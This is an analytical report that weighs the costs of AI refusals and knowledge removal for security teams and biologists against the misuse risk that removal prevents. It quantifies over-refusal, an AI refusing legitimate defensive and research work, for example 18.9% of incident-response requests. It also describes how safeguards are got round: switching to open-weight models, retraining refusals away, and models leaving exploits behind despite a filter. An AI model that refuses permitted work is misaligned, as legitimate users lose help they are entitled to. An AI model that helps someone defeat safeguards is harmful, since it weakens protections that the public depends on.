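| Yearly chance of a significant incident | 4.1% | 9.3% | 11.2% |
| Extra time to contain it | None | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Cost of each extra hour | Not needed | $600 | $11,400 |
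| **Expected cost of slower containment** | $0 | $170 | $31,000 |
| Relative rise in the chance of an incident | None | 1% | 5% |
| Average cost of an incident | Not needed | $1 million | $5 million |
| **Expected cost of extra incidents** | $0 | $930 | $28,000 |
| **Total expected loss a year** | $5 | $2,350 | $160,000 |

The chances of an incident come from a Cyentia Institute model, which gives 9.3% for a typical firm and between 4.1% and 11.2% across the sectors it shows. The middle delay of three hours assumes that the team sends 50 requests during an incident and that the AI model refuses 18.9% of them, the rate Campbell and colleagues found for incident response. It also assumes that each refusal takes up 20 minutes, that substitutes recover a tenth of that time, and that all the rest delays containment. The middle cost per hour is IBM's ceiling, rounded up. The high cost per hour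 is the company's yearly revenue divided by the hours in a year, as if an attack had stopped all its sales. The average costs per incident are the bottom of Verizon's seven-figure range and, roughly, IBM's average. The 24-hour delay and the increases in the chance of an incident are guesses.

In the middle case, the team loses less than $500 per analyst, and more than half of that is wages. In the high case, the team loses two-thirds of a full-time job to the restriction, and a team losing that much would surely find another model.

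The least certain input is the rise in the chance of an incident. In the middle case, a relative rise of only 1.3% would cost as much as all the lost working time. That amounts to one extra incident every 800 years for a company like this one. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small a change at the 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 870,000 companies in each group, so they will probably never measure it directly. They could more practically narrow the estimate with exercises that record how often teams with and without the removed knowledge miss a planted intruder, or how long they take to patch a planted flaw.

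The total also counts only the company's own loss, which can differ greatly from society's. Of the $4.44 million average in IBM's 2025 survey, $1.38 million was lost business, some of which must have gone to competitors. Fines are a transfer to the government. Excluding these transfers lowers the figure. But the total also leaves out losses that fall on others, such as part of the cost of identity theft among the company's customers and any harm to patients who have to go elsewhere during an attack on a hospital.

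The difference between what the user loses and what others lose is largest for people who maintain widely used software. Verizon found that claims from software supply-chain incidents, in which the problem starts in a program that many companies rely on, had a median of about $253,000, and that the top 2.5% exceeded $100 million. If a model cannot explain a flaw to the maintainer of such a program, the maintainer loses an hour, while every company that runs the program stays exposed.

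### Who loses more, attackers or defenders?

Restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers, since attackers can switch to unrestricted models more freely or, as Campbell and colleagues add, retrain a model to stop refusing. The researchers expect the disadvantage to grow as both sides hand more work to autonomous agents. In the annual loss formula, both sides face the same gap g but have a different k. If a restriction adds an hour to a task, and attackers recover 90% of that time by switching models while defenders recover half, attackers lose six minutes and defenders lose 30.

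The results of Saebo and colleagues support the claim that attackers can turn to other models. The open-weight models did better on the risky tasks than even the two closed models that accepted some of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved 21.6% and 41.4%. An attacker who wants an exploit for a known flaw would do better with a model that anyone can download.

The counterargument is that restricting the best models still keeps some help from attackers, particularly less skilled ones. With Mythos Preview, people without security training may be able to produce exploits overnight, which suggests what such attackers could gain without restrictions. The strongest closed models also seem to remain ahead on some tasks. When Saebo and colleagues counted only explanations and the least dangerous proofs of concept as safe, Opus 5.5 solved 66.2% of the safe tasks despite refusing many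 of them, compared with 63.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An unrestricted Opus 5.5 would presumably also be the better tool for an attacker, though the researchers did not test one.

How much this denies a novice depends on how hard it is to switch to an open-weight model. Installing and running a large one takes some skill and expensive hardware, but a novice could avoid both by using a commercial hosting service, as Saebo and colleagues did for all three models. The denial is therefore probably worth most where closed models are clearly better, such as in finding unknown flaws, and worth little for exploiting old flaws that open-weight models already handle.

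Refusal rates also overstate how much help is withheld. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before the provider's filter stopped it, and in 12 tasks either it or GPT-5.6 Terra left behind a working proof of concept or exploit despite the refusal. Newer models from the same companies mostly stop sooner. A model that never learned the method has nothing to leave behind, which is an argument for removal over refusal. But after removal, the developer can no longer lift the restriction for a verified security team, so removal raises the defenders' k unless the developer offers them another model.

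When a security team has an open-weight model ready and its employer permits its use, k is low on both sides and most of the asymmetry disappears. Teams remain at a disadvantage if they have strict purchasing rules, sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside host, or nobody who can run a model locally. This is true of many hospitals and local governments.

A restriction can take much more time from defenders than from attackers and still do more good than harm. Defenders might lose five times as much time, but the restriction could still be worth having if it prevented an attack that would have shut down a hundred hospitals. The asymmetry is a stronger argument against a restriction when the attackers it stops would have done little damage anyway than when a few unskilled people could do a great deal of damage with a model's help.

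## What is a lost research hour worth?

A research hour is harder to value than an hour in a clinic or a security team because the benefit usually comes years later and goes mostly to people outside the laboratory. An analyst can price the hour at what the employer pays for it, at society's average return on research, or at the value of having one particular result sooner. Each price is a possible value of v in the annual loss formula, but adding them would count the same hour more than once.

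### The wage price

Suppose a life scientist in the United States earns $90,000 a year. Benefits add 30%, and overheads such as the building and shared equipment add another 50% to that total. The employer then pays $175,500 a year, or about $98 for each of 1,800 working hours. Since all these inputs are assumptions, we can round this to $100 an hour.

The researcher's wage is a reasonable measure of the employer's loss. A company that pays for ten hours of work and gets nothing for them has lost about $1,000. The wage is a poor guide to everyone else's loss, because patients and other laboratories also use the results. It also depends on who does the work. A doctoral student on a third of that salary might run the same experiment, and an hour's delay would then seem to matter a third as much.

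### The average return on research

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated what the United States gets back from all its research and development (R&D). They imagined that the country stopped innovating for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year of R&D spending, but every later gain in productivity would arrive a year late, so people would be poorer by one year's growth in every year that followed. The ratio of benefits to costs is

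ρ = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is the share of national income that goes to R&D. With g at 1.8%, r at 5% and x/y at 2.7%, the ratio is 13.3. On average, then, $1 of R&D produces $13.30 of benefits in today's money, and the scientist's $100 hour is worth about $1,330. The employer pays for the hour whether or not it produces anything, so society loses the whole $1,330, not the difference between that and the wage.

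The calculation uses totals for the whole economy, so it covers failed projects as well as successes and includes gains to imitators. But it also assumes that R&D causes all productivity growth and that the benefits start at once. Jones and Summers tested both assumptions. A 20-year delay, roughly the lag one study found between academic research and industry gains, cuts the ratio to 4.9. Counting the investment in new equipment that companies need before they can use new ideas cuts it to between 4.0 and 5.3. Other corrections raise it, because official statistics understate product improvements and leave out most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 per dollar as a conservative figure and $10 to $20 with reasonable allowances for inflation bias or health. At those ratios, the hour is worth between $500 and $2,000.

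Newer estimates for public research look higher. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) draw on their earlier work on federal research budgets. They tracked business productivity after budget changes that were largely unexpected and unrelated to the state of the economy, and found a gross return of 140% to 210% on public R&D outside defence. The comparable figures are 67% for all R&D (Jones and Summers) and 55% for private R&D (another study).

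These are yearly rates of return, so multiplying the wage by them would not give the value of an hour. An analyst first has to decide how quickly research loses its value. Assuming it loses 15% a year, with a discount rate of 5%, a 140% return is worth 1.4 / (0.15 + 0.05), or $7 per dollar, and a 210% return is worth $10.50. An hour is then worth $700 to $1,050, well within the range from Jones and Summers. If research never lost its value, the hour would be worth $2,800 to $4,200.

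Fieldhouse and Mertens found no measurable gain in productivity from defence R&D within 15 years. A military laboratory's work on anthrax could still be valuable, because its purpose is protection, which would not show up in business productivity even if the work succeeded.

An average can also be wrong for a particular field. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that the Jones and Summers approach combines public and private research, while results from a single programme may not hold elsewhere. The *Research Agenda* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treats the basic questions of what research spending produces, for whom and how soon as still unsettled. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Clancy reasoned from a much higher figure of $70 of social value per dollar of science, though he put it as an "if".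 At that rate the hour would be worth $7,000.

For dual-use research, the return also depends on whether it includes the harm from misuse. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, built a model that weighs the gains in income and health against the damage from engineered pandemics. An analyst weighing knowledge removal should not use a return that already subtracts this damage. The harm prevented is already counted as a benefit of removal, so subtracting it from the return would count it twice.

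A scientist with less time will drop her least useful task first, if she can tell which it is, so a lost hour may also be worth less than an average one. Jones and Summers doubt that people can tell, citing a venture capital firm whose partners' first ratings of start-ups barely predicted returns. But a scientist probably knows more about which of this week's tasks matter than an investor knows about a new company. Losing a few hours should therefore cost less per hour than the average return implies, and losing several months should cost closer to that average.

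### The value of having one result sooner

The reasoning behind the one-year pause also applies to a single project. Suppose a team is developing a treatment that would prevent 100 deaths a year, worth $1 billion a year at $10 million per death. Delaying the treatment by a year would lose one year of that benefit. If the project cannot proceed until one scientist finishes her work, and she works 1,800 hours a year, each hour she loses costs about $556,000.

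Most projects fail, and the benefits of those that succeed are years away. With a 5% chance of success and a ten-year wait, discounted at 5% a year, the hour is worth about $17,000, but only when the rest of the project is waiting for it. If that is true of one hour in 50, the average hour is worth about $340. The 1-in-50 figure is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. At one in 170 the average falls to the wage price, and at one in 13 it matches the $1,330 from Jones and Summers.

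The hours vary widely around this average. Forty-nine bring no treatment any nearer, and one is worth 170 times the scientist's wage cost. A restriction that slows her literature searches might cost almost nothing, while one that keeps her from working out why a key experiment fails could cost a great deal. Competition also limits the loss, because if another laboratory would reach the same result a month later, a delay can cost at most a month of benefits.

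| Price | Value of one hour | Too high when | Too low when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage cost | About $100 | The scientist makes up the time on tasks that mattered less | Other people benefit from the result |
| Average social return | $500 to $2,000 | The scientist can drop her least useful work | The work protects people without raising productivity |
| One result sooner | $340 on average, $0 for most hours, $17,000 for a few | The analyst picks a famous success as the example | The result also opens up other research |

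An analyst who has already counted the deaths from a delayed vaccine should not also value the vaccine team's lost hours by what an earlier result would have been worth, because that would count the same delay twice.

### How much time do AI models save biologists?

These prices need an estimate of hours, and the evidence on professionals is weak. In the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, AI users saved six days in growing cells, but these were calendar days, not working hours, and the participants were beginners.

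The claims about working scientists are much bolder, and they come from Anthropic, which sells to them. When the company launched Claude for Life Sciences in 2025, it said that checking and compiling work that once took days now took minutes, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic unveils Claude Life Sciences to transform research efficiency*. In June 2026 it launched Claude Science, a workbench that connects its models to scientific databases. CNA's *Anthropic unveils 'Claude Science' for scientific research* reports the company's statement that organisations testing the product had seen significant efficiency gains, so the evidence is the testers' self-reports, passed on by the seller. HLTH (2026) reports the company's claim that researchers sped up parts of drug discovery with Mythos 5. At the Claude Science launch, an Anthropic sales executive said that Claude could now run life science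 research rather than just help with it, according to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*.

A large saving on one task may shorten a project only slightly. Suppose work at a computer takes up 20% of a 2,000-hour project and the rest is laboratory work that AI does not affect. A model that makes the computer work ten times faster saves 360 hours, while a restricted model that makes it only five times faster saves 320. The restriction halves the speed-up but adds only 40 hours, or 2% of the project's original length. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* concedes something similar about drug development as a whole, attributing much of the delay to policy and operations and not to a shortage of scientific ability.

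According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model scored 75.3% on a test of multi-step scientific research, and Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The small gap is reassuring for scientists in general, but it may not reflect the effect on virology or toxicology if the test has few such tasks. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. A protein designer who had to use Opus 5.5 would have a model that scored 2.5 points lower, and she would lose more if its safeguards blocked some of her requests. Neither comparison includes working time.

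One loss is happening now. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. When it offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its Opus models. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2, which reduces the loss for those who are accepted. Nobody appears to have estimated the monetary value of the loss for the rest.

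To illustrate the scale with the annual loss formula, suppose 10,000 biologists without access each meet 100 affected tasks a year, lose half an hour on each, and recover half of that time by other means. Together they lose 250,000 hours a year, worth $25 million at the wage price, $85 million at the average value of an earlier result, and $125 million to $500 million at the social return. Every input is invented, and the choice of price alone changes the answer by a factor of up to 20.

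### What earlier restrictions did to research

The best historical measurement of how much dual-use restrictions hinder legitimate researchers comes from American rules on dangerous pathogens. The government keeps a list of "select agents", organisms and toxins it considers a severe threat, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. After anthrax spores sent through the US mail killed five people in 2001, Congress passed laws that required laboratories to register these agents, secure them and put their staff through background checks, and that barred some groups of people from handling them.

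In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and is not on the select agent list. They counted papers per million dollars of funding, tracked how many scientists entered and left each field, and used shared authorship to measure collaboration.

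| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The control's cost per paper rose about 50% without any new rules. If anthrax and Ebola research had followed the same trend, a million dollars would have produced about 11 anthrax papers and nine Ebola papers after 2002. The actual numbers were 73% and 34% lower. If the rules caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be equivalent to a full-time anthrax researcher losing 1,300 of her 1,800 hours a year and an Ebola researcher losing 620.

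That is almost certainly too much to blame on the rules. Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) re-examined the study in *Pathogen Security* (2015) and found other reasons why costs might have risen. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive, and the study did not consider what kind of research each grant paid for. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants, though this should have affected the control as well. Morse is not neutral, because the CDC helps run the programme and he co-chaired the committee that designed its first version, but his objections are sound. He concludes that the financial effect needs further analysis, not that it was zero.

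Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* also reports that funding for this research rose sharply just as the rules arrived. A sudden increase in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because new teams need equipment and training before they publish. The control does not remove this effect unless *Klebsiella* research had a similar increase. Papers also vary in value. A vaccine trial in monkeys may cost ten times as much as a study of bacterial genes and matter more.

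Other results from Dias and colleagues were more favourable. The total number of papers on the two agents rose, more institutions took part, and the field drew new scientists, although many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Most of the scientists they interviewed thought collaboration had increased but complained that paperwork and limits on sending samples slowed it. The surveys Morse cites were also mixed. Over 20% of researchers asked in 2004 and 2005 said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

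The select agent rules controlled access to organisms, whereas knowledge removal affects one source of advice. A virologist with a restricted AI model still has her virus, her colleagues and her library, so her loss should be much smaller. The study is more useful as a warning about measurement, because anyone who had counted only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm.

### Losses that don't appear as hours

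Suppose a small team can spare 1,500 hours for a new antivenom project, which would take 1,400 hours with the full model and 1,700 with a restricted one. With the restricted model, the team never starts. An analyst who knew about the project might price the extra 300 hours at $30,000, but the loss is the value of the antivenom minus the value of whatever the team does instead. In practice she would probably miss this loss, because a team that never starts sends no requests to the model and adds nothing to q.

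Researchers may also leave the field. Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up select agent research rather than comply with the law, and that many researchers worry an accidental breach would damage their careers. A small rise in departures can shrink a field considerably over time. If 20 people join each year and 10% leave, the field settles at 200 people. If 12% leave, it settles at about 167. Most of those who leave will do useful work elsewhere, so the loss is their specialised knowledge, not their whole output. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite evidence that researchers change course when resources shrink. At 22 universities, cuts to federal funding in a researcher's area led to fewer papers, especially highly cited ones, and to more patents of a kind that others rarely cited. Losing an AI model's help is a much weaker reason to change course than losing a grant.

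Some losses are permanent even if the rule that caused them is later changed. According to Morse, two critics of the select agent rules suggested that many curators had destroyed their collections of microbes instead of registering them. He replies that nobody knows how many collections were lost for this reason, since poor funding had already put some at risk. He adds that officials tried to find new homes for unwanted collections. A laboratory can analyse stored samples later with a better model, but if it stopped collecting samples because it could not interpret them, the gap in its collection is permanent.

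This is most serious for surveillance, the routine testing of people and animals for dangerous pathogens. Suppose an analyst spends three hours on each sample and examines 600 a year. If weaker help raises this to 3.6 hours, she examines only 500 in the same working time. Those 500 samples take 300 extra hours, a loss of $30,000 a year at the wage price. But one sample in six now goes unexamined. If a dangerous new virus turns up in a single sample once every ten years, she will miss one about every 60 years. The average yearly loss from missed viruses is therefore greater than $30,000 if each miss costs more than 60 × $30,000, or $1.8 million. The American government values a statistical life at more than that, and a missed virus could cause many deaths.

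## How much misuse risk does removal take away?

Removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model prevents harm only if someone would have used that knowledge in an attack, needed it to succeed, and could not have got it elsewhere. Researchers have no such cases to count in biology, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so they combine records of other events with expert judgement. Their published estimates cover the risk that AI adds, and working out how much of that risk removal would take away requires a further step.

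### Righetti's estimate for biology

One of the most detailed estimates comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance. It covers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five, with no state or terrorist organisation directing them, releases an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Larger groups, state programmes and non-contagious agents such as anthrax fall outside it, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. He multiplies six quantities:

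Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does. The calculation treats people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else separately.

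The table gives Righetti's main inputs. If a cell has two figures, the second applies to a future in which AI gives much better help.

| Input | Biology doctorate | Science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus (L) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
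| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03, then 0.06 per million | 0.01, then 0.02 per million |
| Release becomes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic (D) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Some of these numbers have far better evidence than others. For A, Righetti scaled up American statistics on degrees and household wealth, and for D he used the history of natural epidemics. L was much harder to estimate because the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought a trained biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could manage. The evidence for R is weaker still. Past cases of terrorists seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while publicly known plots against American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million people. His figure of 0.03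 lies between the two.

The AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial has found that AI enables ten more in every 100 science graduates to complete the laboratory work for a virus as complex as influenza. No published trial has shown this result, and the novice trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear gain with models from 2025. The scenario also assumes that a panel of security specialists has rated the attack plans that graduates write with AI help as satisfactory. Righetti adds his own assumptions that AI doubles the success rate of biologists with doctorates and that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try, because success looks more achievable.

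In Righetti's simulations, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 (with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped discover dangerous new viruses, the total would reach roughly 50,000 deaths a year.

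### Checking the arithmetic

O appears to be the share of people who get through, although the summary table in Righetti's report labels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Under that label, two-thirds of the biologists with doctorates would fail, but elsewhere in the report he calls almost the same figures success rates. The totals also fit success rates better. The printed inputs then give about 124,000 people able to carry out an attack, reasonably close to the simulated 89,000, compared with around 300,000 if O is the share who are stopped. The value for people without doctorates also varies within the report, from 26% in the main tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the text.

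If O is a success rate, multiplying the printed inputs by hand gives probabilities close to the simulated ones but about twice as many deaths as the simulation.

| Result | No AI help, by hand | No AI help, simulated | Much better AI, by hand | Much better AI, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 124,000 | 89,000 | 1.13 million | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 0.15% | 1.14% | 1.05% |
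| Expected deaths per year | 4,100 | 2,000 | 28,400 | 14,000 |

The death estimates differ because Righetti ran the calculation many thousands of times, drawing each input from a range, and reported the median result. Expected loss is an average, and a few enormous losses put the average well above the median, as with the cost of cyber incidents. If the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution with his 90% ranges, the averages are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. The extra deaths would then be about 50,000 a year, compared with 24,000 calculated by hand and 12,000 in the report. The true average depends on how he modelled the worst epidemics, but 12,000 probably understates what his inputs imply.

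By the same multiplication, biologists with doctorates account for roughly three-quarters of the risk without AI help. In the AI scenario they account for roughly a fifth, and most of the rest comes from science and engineering graduates. Nearly half of the total increase depends on the assumption that more people would try, which no experiment has tested.

Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 deaths gives $8.3 million per death. Righetti used a value of a statistical life of $8.75 million, which gives $105 billion before rounding, and left out the economic damage an epidemic would do. On the web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly chance instead rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase equivalent to about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion, which implies $12 million per death. Anyone quoting the estimate should say which version it comes from.

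The choice of VSL matters as much here as it does for delayed diagnoses. At the $14.1 million that the US health department uses, 12,000 deaths come to $169 billion. At $3 million, which Righetti lists as a value that takes poorer countries into account, they come to $36 billion. An analyst should use the same value for patients whose care is delayed by removal.

### What other forecasters think

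Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed Righetti's draft and made their own estimates. Both groups' median estimates for the AI scenario were lower than his, and the specialists' was the lowest.

| Forecaster | Yearly chance of an epidemic, no AI help | With much better AI | Deaths per year, no AI help | With much better AI | Extra deaths |
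|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| The six specialists | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Valued at $8.75 million each, the extra deaths come to $105 billion, about $53 billion and about $18 billion a year. Subtracting one median from another is crude, because the median of the individual increases could be different. The 90% ranges are also far wider than the gaps between the rows. For the 11 reviewers, the range for deaths in the AI scenario is 550 to 250,000.

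The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before they answered, which probably pulled their estimates towards his. A larger survey avoided this problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This event requires ten times as many deaths as Righetti's but, unlike his, includes laboratory accidents.

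The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It is odd that the second figure is lower, since enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus is a far greater change than a high test score. The experts may have treated each scenario as a general sign of dangerous AI, in which case the exact figures matter less than the shared judgement that the risk would rise four- or fivefold.

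### The sceptical case

Some researchers doubt that AI adds much risk. Righetti cites Peppin and colleagues (2024) among those who regard the debate as speculative. Some of his own evidence supports these doubts. Bioterrorist attacks killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019. Some of the experts he interviewed said that new students need months to carry out the relevant procedures, even with a supervisor beside them. He estimates that only 16% of attackers willing to spend one month on such a project would still be working on it after six. AI would therefore have to help beginners before most of them gave up. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor".

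Supporters of the estimates can answer some of these objections. Nine recorded deaths are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in several centuries. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most of the experts in the survey thought AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk had by then moved from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

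But the test measures advice, and the sceptics' main argument is about manual skill and perseverance. On that question, the laboratory trial is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the test score is for their opponents. The trial is weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable, and about trained biologists, whom it did not study. If the sceptics are right, removal prevents little misuse. Even if they are wrong, removal would not prevent the 2,000 deaths a year that Righetti attributes to attackers without AI help.

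### From the risk of AI to the effect of removal

None of these forecasts isolates knowledge removal. The survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, comes closest, because it asked experts about safeguards. The estimate of 1.25% fell to 0.4% if the leading AI models were all proprietary and could not be downloaded, developers protected them against attempts to get around their safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, and none of them requires a developer to delete knowledge from a model.

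The value of removal therefore depends on what is already in place. If removal were the only safeguard and worked perfectly, it could lower the annual chance of an epidemic by up to 0.95 percentage points. If a developer added it after the whole package, only about 0.1 points of AI's contribution would remain, or somewhat more if DNA screening had also reduced the risk that exists without AI. Each epidemic in the survey kills at least 100,000 people, so the first reduction would prevent at least 950 expected deaths a year and the second at least 100. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, they would prevent about 24,000 and 2,500.

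An analyst can write the benefit of removal from one AI model as

B = U × m × s × d

where U is the number of extra deaths per year if attackers could use AI freely. The share of that harm for which no other AI model would have served is m, the share that this model's other safeguards would have let through is s, and the share for which the attacker cannot restore or supply the missing knowledge is d. Nobody has measured the last three for any AI model.

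#### Other models

When an attacker can get equally good help from another model, m is close to zero. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and one removes its hazardous knowledge. Attackers move to the other four, and the risk barely changes. If the others follow, the last company to remove the knowledge appears to achieve the whole reduction. An analyst could credit each company with a fifth of the joint reduction, but that share does not predict what would happen if one company reversed its decision.

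Attackers and legitimate users can often use the same substitutes. An open-weight model that recovers most of a virologist's lost time could also help an attacker, so an analyst who assumes a low k in the annual loss formula should normally assume a low m as well. The exception is a laboratory or hospital whose rules forbid the alternative model.

#### Other safeguards

When users can reach a model only through the developer's service, filters may already block most dangerous requests, so s could be small. The developer can also watch for repeated attempts and suspend accounts. With an open-weight model, users can switch off filters and train away refusals, so removing hazardous knowledge is one of the few safeguards that remain after download. Removal is therefore likely to reduce misuse risk more in an open-weight model than in a closed one of the same ability. DNA screening helps in both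 cases, since an attacker with perfect advice still has to buy materials. Righetti lists classifiers, data filtering and controlled access as measures that could substantially reduce the risk, but does not estimate how much each would contribute.

#### How long the knowledge stays out

Removal lasts only if attackers cannot easily put the knowledge back. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, text models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much retraining on hazardous material as models that relied on methods applied after training. However, Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored what filtering had removed from a protein model. The two findings are compatible because the protein model needed a set of sequences that a specialist could assemble, whereas the text models had to learn a broad subject.

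The average attacker's skill at retraining may matter less than it seems, because once one capable person restores an open-weight model and publishes it, everyone else can download it, and d falls sharply for people who could not have restored it themselves. With a closed model, the developer keeps the only copy and can refuse to retrain it on hazardous material.

Filtered models can still use documents that a user supplies, so filtering does less to stop people who already have the right material than people who do not know what to look for.

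#### An example with invented shares

Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from one closed model. The middle case below uses Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths and invented values for the other inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths a year from free use of AI (U) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Share for which no other model would serve (m) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
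| Share that other safeguards would let through (s) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Share that cannot restore the knowledge (d) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Deaths prevented a year (B) | 0.5 | 168 | 2,700 |
| Value at $8.75 million per death | $4 million | $1.5 billion | $24 billion |

In the middle case, removal prevents 1.4% of the 12,000 deaths that AI adds, so a developer who claimed to prevent all of them would overstate the benefit about seventyfold. The low case uses the six specialists' figure for U, but most of the difference between the low and high results comes from m and s.

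The multiplication can still overstate the benefit, because the inputs are linked. Someone skilled enough to get past a developer's filters is also more likely to find another model or restore missing knowledge. If s is 20% but d is only 30% among the people who get through, the middle case falls from 168 deaths to 72. Developers could use the red-team exercises they already run to help measure this effect. A team that has got past the filters on a model with the hazardous knowledge could try the same tasks on a version without it, with access to other models and documents, and record how often it still succeeds.

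### Estimates for cyber attacks

Analysts of cyber attacks have an advantage because attacks happen every day and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built for the non-profit SaferAI and its partners, covering scenarios from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The result is a yearly loss in dollars, so deaths and injuries count only through their economic cost.

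One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to split the attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each one. Small improvements at every stage can then compound into a large one. If AI makes success at each of five stages 10% more likely, for example, the whole attack becomes 61% more likely to succeed.

They first estimated the losses without AI, mostly from incident data gathered before criminals used it widely. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench (40 competition exercises) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure, which ends with a simulation that carries each expert's uncertainty through to the total.

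Nine security experts made these judgements for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for that scenario alone, so for the other eight scenarios the team instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

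In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 increased expected losses. Losses were much higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both tests. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts. Murray and colleagues advise, with good reason, against using their exact figures for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. One human expert also gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

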